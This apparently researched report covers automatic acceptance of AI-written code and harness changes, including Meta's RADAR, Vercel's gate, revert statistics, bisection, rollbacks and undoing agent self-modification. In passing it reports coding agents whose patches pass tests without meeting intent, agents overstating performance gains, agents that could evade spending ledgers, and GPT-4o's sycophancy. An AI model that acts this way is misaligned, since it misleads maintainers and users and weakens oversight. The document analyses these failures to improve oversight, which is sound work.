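Later benchmarks are meant to judge code by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers wrote the criteria for tasks from their own projects and marked some as ones a change must meet to be merged. One task was to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so a test of the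 program's current behaviour couldn't detect the problem. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the message would be split between two places.

FrontierCode also runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes both before and after a fix is no evidence that the fix worked. A gate could run the same check with little computation and store the result.

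In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A patch scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. Much newer models therefore still often fall short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. The scores don't measure the share of test-passing patches that a maintainer would refuse, so they don't update METR's figure.

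Maintainers' approval is also limited evidence that a change was an improvement. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes in which coding agents tried to fix slow or wasteful code in public projects. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. The researchers reran 30 of the merged changes and found that 18 delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine had no significant benefit or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered.

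Merge decisions were more closely related to the project's past experience with the agent than to the type of fix or the evidence supplied. Projects were more likely to accept a change from an agent with a good record there, whether or not anyone measured the result. A log could show which accepted changes were never measured by storing the claimed and measured speed-ups in separate fields and leaving the second blank if nobody ran the measurement.

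## Are automatically accepted changes reversed more often than reviewed ones?

If a team often has to revert changes that its gate accepted, the gate is probably too lenient. The few companies that have published figures mostly report fewer reverts among automatically accepted changes than among others. But their gates accept only changes that already look safe, and faults that nobody notices don't lead to reverts.

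The largest set of figures comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), the company's automatic review system. In one year, monthly changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of the increase. The amount of code per change roughly doubled, and the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell. Meta built RADAR to accept simple changes without waiting for reviewers.

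### RADAR's checks

RADAR first sorts changes by source, because the source determines which checks apply. A *codemod* is a program that makes the same kind of edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated function. Some codemods are deterministic, while others use a language model, so their edits vary. A *runbook* is a stored set of instructions for RACER, Meta's coding agent, to do one type of task, such as deleting unused code.

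| Source | Default risk threshold | Language-model review | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | None | No | Approve the codemod once |
| AI codemod | Safest 20% of changes | Yes | Can object before the change lands |
| RACER runbook | Safest 50% if Meta has put it on an approved list, otherwise 20% | Yes | Can object before the change lands |
| Human author | Safest 5% | Yes | Review the change after it lands, unless it passes a stricter check |

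An AI-written change from a runbook goes through six steps before it lands, Meta's word for entering the shared code:

1. **Eligibility.** The runbook must have a good enough record.
2. **Fixed rules.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under the US financial-reporting law known as SOX, and code that needs additional reviews.
3. **Risk score.** A machine-learned model predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident, a failure in Meta's live services. The change must rank below the threshold.
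4. **Language-model review.** A model reads the code and looks for safe edits, such as formatting, and for signs of risk, such as logic errors. It accepts the change only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. **Validation.** The change must pass deterministic checks, which don't depend on a language model's judgment.
6. **Delay.** The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

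If a change fails a check, it goes to a human reviewer. Each organization within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold so far that the risk score effectively no longer filters bots' changes. Changes "accepted by RADAR" can therefore have passed quite different sets of checks.

### How the log affects later decisions

RADAR uses the results of a runbook's past changes to decide whether to accept new ones. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have landed a minimum number of changes, caused no production incidents, and had low rates of reverts and human rejections. Daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, and Meta raises the cap for runbooks with established records.

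A denylist permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so they can't change the testing system without human oversight. This name filter is crude because a runbook with another name might also edit tests, and the language-model review treats added tests as safe.

RADAR blocks a runbook that has a history of reverts, even if it allows another runbook to make identical edits. For this to work, the log has to link every revert and incident to a change, and every change to its runbook. If an engineer repairs a bad edit without marking the repair as a revert, the edit doesn't count against the runbook.

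A short clean record is also weak evidence. If *n* independent changes have caused no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the true incident rate is about 3/*n*. For 100 changes the limit is 3%, which would mean 60 incidents a day at 2,000 changes a day. After 10,000 clean changes it falls to 0.03%, so there is good reason to raise the cap gradually as the record grows.

### Meta's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, and its volume has reached 25,000 reviews a day. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR changes are reverted at one third the rate of other changes and cause production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Both differences are statistically significant.

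Adams and colleagues calculate the revert and incident rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR landed only 62% of those, and it isn't clear whether any of the other 38% landed. If none did, they couldn't have been reverted and should be excluded. The revert rate would then be about 54% of the rate for other changes, instead of a third, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes. If people landed some of the 38%, the rates partly reflect human decisions. The totals also combine changes by bots and human authors, so they don't give a separate revert rate for AI-written changes.

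During the rollout, Meta moved a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31%, but Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate. They conclude that the move didn't make RADAR less safe, but their revert and incident figures cover the whole rollout. Those figures can stay low even if the newly admitted changes are worse. If the log holds each change's risk score, Meta can check by calculating the revert rate for only the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles.

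### Would these changes have been safe anyway?

RADAR selects for low risk, so its changes were safer than average before it reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, so the comparison can't establish the effect of the automatic review itself.

Their illustration of the risk score gives an idea of how strong the selection could be. In it, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% of changes therefore cause 40% of the incidents, and the ratio of the two incident rates is

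$$
\frac{0.60/0.10}{0.40/0.90} = 13.5.
$$

Flagged changes would have 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest before any automatic review took place.

A stricter threshold could produce a larger gap. Suppose RADAR accepted exactly the safest half of all changes, and that half would have caused 2% of incidents under any kind of review. The other half would then have an incident rate 49 times as high, which is almost all of the reported difference. The 2% is hypothetical, but a good risk score might come close to it.

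RADAR also admits a runbook only if it has had no recent incidents and few reverts, so low rates afterwards are partly a result of which runbooks were admitted. The gap is much wider for incidents than for reverts. One would expect this if selection explains much of the gap, because Meta built the score mainly to predict incidents.

Meta has one piece of evidence that addresses the effect of human review more directly. Domain experts examined all the incidents from RADAR's changes and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is brief and not entirely clear. The experts made this judgment in hindsight, and Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents.

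### A closer comparison at Vercel

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* compares low-risk changes with other low-risk changes, which removes some of the selection problem. Vercel is a web-hosting company, and the repository contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. It gets over 400 pull requests a week, and a language model labels each pull request high-risk or low-risk. An agent can approve low-risk changes, but a person must approve high-risk ones, such as those to payments or security.

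Engineers could still ask for a review of a low-risk change, and did so for 43% of them.

| Group | Pull requests | Reverted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-risk, no human review | 671 | 0 |
| Low-risk, reviewed by a person | 513 | 2 (0.39%) |
| Baseline for the repository | – | 1.7% |

The bottom two rows show how much the selection of changes can affect revert rates. Before the experiment, a person had to approve every change, yet low-risk changes had less than a quarter of the baseline revert rate. That gap is larger than the one Meta reports between RADAR's changes and others. The result is based on only two reverts, but it makes it plausible that selecting low-risk changes could alone explain Meta's lower revert rate.

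The top two rows are consistent with review making no difference. If both groups had the same true revert rate, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. But the rows are also consistent with some harm from skipping review, because the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be up to 0.6% even though none of the 671 were reverted. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have picked the ones that worried them. The reviews were often slight, since 70% of the voluntary ones contained no comments.

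A better experiment would randomly assign half of the eligible changes to human review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the reversal rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, each half would need about 6,000 changes, roughly ten times as many as Vercel had. At RADAR's volume, Meta could collect that many within days.

Human approval did not guarantee safety either. Only one deployment rollback during the experiment involved an incident, and it reversed a change that the classifier had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

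The experiment improved the repository's records. Under mandatory review, 52% of approvals had no documentation. Now each pull request gets a risk label, a reason and quotations from the diff. But the model labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code, and some risks, like change 417's, aren't visible in the diff.

### Trying out a gate before relying on it

Vercel first ran its classifier silently and spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. Engineers could then see the labels and dispute them before the agent started approving changes. Vercel had decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate passed 5.1%, three times the baseline. This limit was loose for low-risk changes, whose revert rate would have had to rise about 13-fold from 0.39% to reach it. Vercel also used a stricter safety threshold of 1% when it analysed the results.

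Teams on GitHub can run a similar trial with Copilot. According to GitHub, every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, even if an administrator hasn't allowed Copilot to approve it. A team could store these assessments for a few months and compare them with later reverts before letting Copilot approve pull requests.

RADAR excludes open-source code, so *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding* (PyTorch, 2026) describes a planned open-source version with a narrower use. It would accept changes automatically only for maintainers who can already approve changes to those files. The stated aim is to save time on easy reviews without lowering the standard for accepting code. At the time of the plan, PyTorch didn't accept unreviewed AI-generated code into its main repository and experimented with such code in separate ones. Results from this version would therefore provide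 little evidence about agents that work without a trusted author.

### What a revert rate misses

A revert rate depends on how often people notice faults as well as on how many there are. Let *f* be the share of changes that are faulty, *d* the chance that someone notices a fault, and *v* the chance that staff then revert the change instead of repairing it with another edit. If *p* is the share of changes that staff revert for other reasons, such as caution, then

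$$
\text{revert rate} = f\,d\,v + p.
$$

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, whether a person reviews them or a gate accepts them. Staff notice and revert 30 of the 40 faulty changes that a person reviewed, but only 10 of the 40 that a gate accepted. The revert rate for gate-accepted changes would then be one third of the rate for reviewed changes, the same ratio as Meta's, even though both groups have the same share of faulty changes.

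*d* could be lower for automatically accepted changes because nobody has read the code, so nobody may recognize it as the cause when something goes wrong. Low-risk changes also tend to have faults that are easy to overlook. If an edit breaks a logging function, for example, staff may find out only when they need the missing log. Change 417 would have counted as a success for its first month.

Reverts for other reasons can also distort the rate. PyTorch describes outside contributors' changes that Meta reverted because they broke something in its internal systems, which the contributors couldn't see or test. Two projects with equally good code could therefore have different revert rates. Adams and colleagues note that engineers sometimes revert a change as a precaution or fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that it can be hard to tell which of several changes made close together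 caused a failure.

A fair comparison also tracks every change for the same length of time after it is merged, such as 60 days, because a change merged yesterday has had little time to fail. Otherwise, a company's revert rate can fall simply because it is merging more changes and a larger share of them are new.

### Anthropic's growing number of changes

*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure may be closer to a peak than an average, since Willison (2026), writing under the same title, describes the company's chart as peaking at 30,401 on 9 September. Git had become a bottleneck, so Anthropic moved its main repository to its own version control system, Scion, and built a new review tool, Antique. An outside auditor would now need access to these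 in-house systems to trace a change's lineage.

Anthropic's published revert figures come from a separate repository, the one for Claude Code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, report that the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have had 20% more reverts. The figures cover all merged changes, so they don't compare automatic acceptance with human approval.

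On this team, agents look for bugs in each pull request, other agents vote on their findings, and a separate pass checks security. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though some files always need human approval. The team tries to reduce the time people spend on reviews and monitors revert and incident rates for signs that it has reduced it too much. These rates reflect only the faults people notice, and noticing them may become harder as people read less of the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

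InfoQ also describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Many of those rounds may have fixed real faults, but the last version may also have passed by luck, as can happen with repeated tries at a benchmark. The provenance record should therefore include the number of rounds.

### Checking changes that nobody has reverted

A company can look for unnoticed faults by having people examine a sample of accepted changes. Anthropic does this, according to its deputy chief information security officer, Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The company logs every automatic approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. The security team also directly tests what new AI reviewers miss by trying to get malicious changes past them.

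Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. Checks tend to be better at catching known failures than new ones.

A weighted sample needs some care, because its faults aren't typical of all changes. Suppose a gate accepts 900 routine changes and 100 riskier ones. People check 45 of the routine changes (5%) and find one fault, and check 50 of the riskier ones (50%) and find five. To estimate the total, they divide each count by the share they checked:

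$$
\frac{1}{0.05} + \frac{5}{0.50} = 30.
$$

About 3% of the 1,000 changes are therefore faulty, whereas dividing the six faults by the 95 checked changes would give 6.3%. The estimate is rough because it relies heavily on the one fault in the routine group, but a larger sample would improve it. Anyone repeating this calculation later will need the log to include each change's chance of selection. If staff had reverted only 10 faulty changes out of the 1,000, the revert rate would leave out about two thirds of the estimated faults.

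## How is a bad code or harness change found and undone?

When an accepted change does harm, staff usually see a symptom first, such as duplicate customers, a failing test or user complaints, and then have to work out which change caused it. There can be many changes to check, since more than 25,000 would be merged in a day at the rate Anthropic reported for September 2026.

### Bisection

*Bisection* searches the history by repeatedly halving it. A program starts with an old version that doesn't have the fault and a newer one that does, and tests the version halfway between them. If that version has the fault, the bad change is in the earlier half, and otherwise it is in the later half. The program repeats this until one change is left. Doubling the number of changes adds only one test, so finding one bad change among 25,000 takes about 15 tests (2<sup>15</sup> is 32,768).

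The weakness is that one wrong answer sends the search into the half without the culprit. If each test has a 5% chance of error, the chance that all 15 are right is only

$$
0.95^{15} \approx 0.46.
$$

Running each test three times and taking the majority result reduces the error rate per step to about 0.7% and raises the chance that all 15 steps are correct to about 90%. This takes about 31 runs on average if the program skips the third run whenever the first two agree.

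Programmers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail on the same code. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues at Google (2023) found in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* that adding more reruns at every step of the search kept using more compute while accuracy levelled off. Their algorithm instead tracks the probability that each suspect change caused the failure, and the probability that none of them did.

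Suppose there are four suspects and the test fails by chance 10% of the time. Each of the five possibilities starts at 20%. If the test fails on the version just after change 2, changes 1 and 2 rise to about 43% each, and the other possibilities fall to about 4% each. If it fails there again, changes 1 and 2 rise to 49% each. The program uses these probabilities to choose which version to test next, so it concentrates its reruns on the changes still in doubt.

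The algorithm assumes that a test never passes by accident when the fault is present. This is a poor assumption for agents, because an agent with a harmful instruction will still complete many tasks correctly. Benchmark scores are also unreliable for bisection. If a change lowers an agent's success rate from 66% to 60%, a version's score on a 50-task benchmark will fall on the wrong side of the 63% midpoint about a third of the time. Reducing that error rate to 5% would take about 700 tasks at every step.

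A test for the specific symptom works better. In the invented case, staff could build a fake database that saves a new customer and then drops the connection before confirming the save. If the agent creates the customer again, that version has the fault. After the search, staff should run the test several more times on the suspected version and its parent, which takes little extra work and can catch a wrong result.

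### Faults that need two changes

Bisection would produce a misleading result in the invented case. The agent creates duplicate customers only if it has both the retry rule (417) and the database tool (419). The fault first appears when the gate accepts 419, so bisection would identify only 419. Removing the database tool would stop the duplicates, but the retry rule would remain and could do the same harm with the next tool that writes data.

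Staff can find the other change in the pair with a second search. They add the database tool to older versions of the agent and look for the earliest version that then produces duplicates, which leads them to change 417. This search takes up to 15 more tests for a history of 25,000 changes, and it works only if the tool can run on those older versions. If record 419 lists 417 as a dependency, staff can test that pair first.

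Changes made at the same time can also clash. One programmer may rename a function while another adds code that uses the old name. Each change passes its tests alone, but the merged code fails. Hammant (2016), in *CI, Breaking Builds, Bisecting, And Reverting*, says that once Google verified each commit separately, a change could break the build only through this kind of unlucky timing. Bisection identifies whichever change was merged last as the cause, although neither is wrong by itself.

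A long history may also contain several unrelated faults, or versions that don't build. Collabora's *kernelci automated bisection* (2018) warns that either can lead the search to the wrong change in the Linux kernel. Searching more often reduces the problem because fewer changes then separate the good version from the bad one.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

Users of Claude Code began reporting worse results in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the reports to three changes.

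| In effect | Change | Result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to reduce delays | Users found the agent less intelligent | Reverted |
| 26 March to 10 April | Old reasoning cleared from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive | Fixed |
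| 16 to 20 April | New instruction limiting the length of the agent's messages | Lower coding quality, in combination with other prompt changes | Reverted |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

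The overlap also makes it harder to confirm a diagnosis. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, but the bug in idle sessions remained active for another three days. A team that reverts one of two harmful changes may see complaints continue and wrongly conclude that the change it reverted was harmless.

The idle-session bug was hard to find even on its own. It had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the product displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to discover and confirm the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when given the faulty changes and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

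Anthropic found the harmful length instruction through *ablation*, removing one part of the current version at a time and measuring the effect. The instruction had lowered two models' scores by 3% on one evaluation, though the evaluations run before release had shown no decline. Ablation doesn't depend on the order in which changes arrived, so it suits a prompt with many interacting lines. But it needs a test for every line, and it can miss a fault that either of two lines would cause alone, because removing one of them leaves the fault in place.

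People helped review these changes, so the case isn't evidence that automatic acceptance caused the decline. It does show that a log also needs to link each user session to the exact version and settings it used, including any experiments, so staff can compare complaints from sessions with and without a particular change. Merge dates alone don't allow this comparison when changes reach users in stages.

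### Revert, roll back or fix forward

Once staff know the culprit, they have to decide how much to undo. Suppose the invented company has accepted two more changes since the database tool. Change 420 adds a column to the customer database, and 421 closes a security hole. In this graph, each arrow points to the change that another relies on:

```
420 new database column  →  419 database tool  →  417 retry rule
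421 security fix
```

| Response | What the company keeps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revert 417 | 419, 420 and 421 | The database tool fails when the connection drops |
| Revert 420, then 419, then 417 | 421 | The company loses the tool, and the new column stays in the database |
| Roll back to the original agent | None of these changes | The security hole opens again, and the new column stays |
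| Fix forward: make the agent check whether a command took effect before repeating it | All four, with 417 corrected | The fix is new and may have faults of its own |

Git reports a conflict if a later change has edited the same line, but not if a later change only relies on that line. It would therefore revert change 417 without a warning, even though the database tool needs the retries. This is why the company has to rerun its tests after a revert.

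Reverting changes from newest to oldest avoids many conflicts because each change is removed from the text it was originally applied to. *CCCE* (2026), a proposed system for maintaining company code, is meant to make reverting easier by grouping edits into units, so that staff can undo one that fails without removing the others.

Database changes are harder to undo. Removing the code for change 420 doesn't remove the column it added, and the older code may fail if the database now requires a value there. Deleting the column would destroy whatever customers had entered in it. Restoring a backup would also lose every customer added since the backup. The other parts of a full deployment must match too. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) lists program images, configuration files, database schemas (how the data is structured) and secrets such as passwords.

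A forward fix is often safer when the old code can't read the new data, when many later changes rely on the faulty one, or when reverting would remove security fixes. A revert is better when the change is recent and little depends on it, especially if nobody yet understands the fault. At Google, where a revert is called a rollback, the rule was "rollback first, ask questions later", according to jmmv.dev's *dont rollback rollbacks* (2018). Reverting first lets engineers work on a proper fix without leaving everyone else with broken code.

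Merging the same branch again doesn't restore a reverted change, because the original commits are still in Git's history. Artsy's *Git Reverts* (2017) describes a developer who hit this problem after fixing the tests that had prompted a revert. One solution is to revert the revert and then add the fix. The log should link all these commits and include the reason for the revert. Otherwise, the generator may propose the faulty retry rule again, and the gate may accept it on the same result of 33 out of 50.

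### Knight Capital

In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital made an ongoing failure worse by removing new code, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It ran on eight servers and still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and didn't test Power Peg again.

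In July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

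While looking for the cause, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the flag kept arriving and now started Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

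The old code had been harmless when no incoming order used the flag, but orders were now using it when staff restored that code. Before rolling back, a team should therefore check what else has changed since the old version was last in use, and which version each machine is running. Comparing file hashes across the eight servers would have shown that one was different.

Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Pausing a system stops further harm even if the team is wrong about the cause, so it is often a better first step than a hurried rollback. Knight had a chance to pause before trading opened that morning, when one of its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

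### Automatic reverts

If a program can find the change that caused a failure, it can also revert that change without waiting for a person. Google had to work out when this was safe because its engineers add changes too quickly to run every test on each one first. Google runs many tests later, on batches of changes, and when a test fails, a program searches for the change that caused it.

*SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search identified the right change for 99.54% of broken tests, but only 77.37% of the changes it blamed had broken a test. The two rates can differ because one bad change can break many tests. Suppose 1,000 tests break and the search is right about 995 of them. If 17 bad changes caused those 995 failures and the search blames a different harmless change for each of the other five, it has blamed 22 changes, of which 17 (77%) are bad.

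At Google, reverting every blamed change would have removed an estimated 20 to 130 wrongly blamed changes a day. Each author would then have had to investigate another team's tests. At Meta, a mistaken revert could also count against the runbook that made the change, since RADAR considers past reverts.

At the time, Google reverted a change only if at least ten broken tests pointed to it. Henderson and colleagues compared this rule with a machine-learned model that also used information such as how flaky each test had been. Over about two weeks, the ten-test rule caught 26.3% of the changes that had broken tests, and 1.5% of its reverts were wrong. The model caught 55.7%, and 0.5% of its reverts were wrong, but people still had to deal with almost half of the bad changes.

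The ten-test rule would not help much with harness changes. A company may have only one benchmark for its agent, so a bad change would be blamed for only one failing test, and changes blamed for few failing tests are the most likely to have been blamed wrongly.

More recent settings at Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, are also cautious. Its culprit finder, *LUCI Bisection*, handles failed tests and compile failures, in which the code can't be turned into a working program. As of May 2026, the configuration in Chromium's *luci bisection* let it submit up to four reverts a day for compile failures. For failed tests, it could draft up to ten reverts a day but submit none, so a person had to decide whether to submit them. Compile failures are usually less random than test failures, which may be why Chromium treats them differently. The daily cap limits the damage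 if the culprit finder goes wrong.

An automatic revert is also an automatically accepted change, so it needs its own provenance record. In that record, the culprit finder is the generator, and the evidence includes the test results from each step of its search for the bad change.

### Undoing changes an agent made while running

Git can restore an earlier version of a prompt or program if someone saved it. But an agent can also change its settings while running, register new tools or open network connections, and Git doesn't automatically save those changes. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes could be undone.

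Their simplest example is a change that sets a timeout to 60 seconds. Afterwards, the agent's settings contain only the new value, so the system has to save the old one, 30, before making the change. It also has to save whether there was a timeout at all, because if there wasn't, undoing the change means deleting the setting.

A fixed instruction to "set the timeout back to 30" would work for this agent but fail for another whose timeout had been 45. EvoUndo therefore tests the undo procedure from many starting states. If *s* is the starting state, *m* the change, *w* the program that saves the old values and *u* the undo program, the result is

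$$
\hat{s} = u\bigl(m(s),\, w(s),\, R_m(s)\bigr).
$$

*R<sub>m</sub>*(*s*) is a list of anything the change created, such as a network connection, which *w* couldn't have saved in advance. The test passes if *ŝ* is equivalent to *s*, ignoring details such as timestamps, and the parts of the harness that the change wasn't supposed to touch are the same as before. In the main experiment, the undo procedure first had to work in all ten development states. It then had to work in at least 19 of the 20 hidden states in each of two groups, one of which had unfamiliar structures.

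A language model proposed one change for each of 600 tasks, and 478 of the changes improved the agent's performance on their task. Of these, 197 (41%) failed the undo test, but a gate that checked only performance would have accepted them.

Many of the failures came from the limited set of undo commands. The basic set could restore settings, prompts, registered tools and routing rules. With those commands, an ideal solver, a program with access to information the model didn't have, could undo only 48 of the 197 changes. An extended set could also restore files, network connections and the order of processing steps, and it could undo several things in the right sequence. For example, if a change inserts a rate limiter at the start of a chain of steps, the undo program has to remove the limiter and restore the chain's order. With the extended set, the solver could undo 191 of the changes.

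The language model did almost as well with the extended commands. In up to four attempts, with general feedback about its errors, it wrote working undo procedures for 180 of the 197 changes. It wrote no working procedures with the basic commands and the same feedback.

Sah and colleagues simulated all the harness states, so the 41% failure rate may not apply to agents in real use. In another experiment with 300 new tasks, making the test stricter by increasing the number of development states from 2 to 20 reduced wrongly approved undo procedures from 16.8% to none, but it also reduced the share of failures that the system repaired from 49.7% to 35.0%.

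Where it was possible, saving a snapshot of the affected parts worked better than EvoUndo. When other changes had affected different parts of the harness, snapshots restored the right state in all 300 tasks, compared with 243 for EvoUndo. When the other changes had affected the same part, snapshots succeeded in 159 tasks and EvoUndo in 131. So a company should save snapshots where it can, and consider generated undo programs only for parts it can't copy directly.

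An agent can also undo changes to itself. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that revises its own search methods and tools during a task. Each new component comes with a tracked way to remove it, and the agent has withdrawn some of its earlier revisions. The record of past experiments stays in place when the agent withdraws a revision, so it keeps the evidence that led it to make or withdraw the change.

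### Permissions after a rollback

A rollback should restore an agent's old code without restoring its old permissions. Suppose the invented company responds to the duplicate customers by taking away the agent's right to write to the database. If that right is listed in the agent's configuration files, restoring last month's files would give it back. It would also bring back any leaked password in those files that the company had since replaced.

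Spending limits have a similar problem. If an agent may spend $100 and has spent $70, restoring its original state could make the full $100 available again. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes keeping permissions in a separate ledger that the agent can't edit. In this system, a restored agent counts as a new generation, even if every file matches an old version. It gets a new number and needs a new authorization decision, and its earlier spending still counts against the limit.

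The ledger also covers agents that make copies of themselves. Two copies of the agent with $30 left must share that amount, because otherwise they could spend $60. When one version replaces another, the ledger blocks the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so a crash during the switch can't leave both able to make payments.

Zhu and Wang tested 32 decisions in two versions of the system, including cases it should refuse, and all 64 results were as expected. They also repeated the tests around a modified tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine. These tests are small. The guarantees also hold only if every protected action passes through the ledger's checks, and an agent that kept a working database password could bypass those checks.

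### Actions outside the system

None of these methods can take back an email or a payment. When Knight's program stopped sending orders, the firm still owned billions of dollars' worth of shares it hadn't meant to buy.

Staff have to offset such effects with new actions, known as *compensation*. In the invented case, they would merge the duplicate customers and refund anyone who was charged twice. The provenance log shows that the agent first used the retry rule at 10:05 on 4 May, so they can search the agent's activity log from that time for repeated commands. They still need to check each apparent duplicate, because two customers with the same name may be different people.

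Some of these actions are easier to prevent than to compensate for. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) describes a queue that holds an agent's writes and deletions until a person approves them. A company could limit the delay by holding only the actions it would struggle to put right, such as large payments and permanent deletions.

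## Can a change to a model's weights be undone?

Staff can delete the retry rule from the agent's instructions because it is one line of text. Suppose the invented company had instead trained the agent's model to retry failed commands. The company could still restore an earlier checkpoint, but removing only that behavior would be much harder because any later training would have built on it.

### Why subtraction gives the wrong answer

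A training program repeatedly measures the model's errors on a small batch of data and adjusts the weights to reduce them. If *w<sub>t</sub>* is the set of weights before step *t* and *B<sub>t</sub>* is the batch, then in the simplest case

$$
w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t, B_t).
$$

Here *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* sets the step size. The gradient depends on the current weights, so each update depends on all earlier updates.

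Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. The first example is 8, so the weight moves to 4. The second is 6, so it moves to 5. If the first example turns out to be bad, subtracting its update of 4 leaves a weight of 1. But a model trained only on the second example would have a weight of 3, because that example would have moved the weight by 3 instead of 1.

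People can get the earlier model back only if someone saved it. Rerunning one training step is easy, but training a large model takes many thousands of steps, each involving billions of weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explained in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that there is no efficient way to calculate what one training example contributed to a neural network.

| Method | Cost | What it removes |
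|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier checkpoint | Very low, if a copy exists | Everything learned since, good and bad |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Up to the cost of the original training | All of the data's influence on this model |
| Train the behaviour away | Low | The behaviour in situations like those in the new training |
| Subtract a weight difference | Very low | Part of the behaviour, sometimes with other abilities |
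| Apply machine unlearning to the finished model | Low | Usually the behaviour, while much of the knowledge remains |

### Restoring a checkpoint: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after an update made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

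For such an update, OpenAI tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

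Most of the evidence supported a release. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. None of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy.

People at OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and approved the release, so the update was not accepted automatically. An automatic gate that used only the scores and user ratings would probably have accepted it too.

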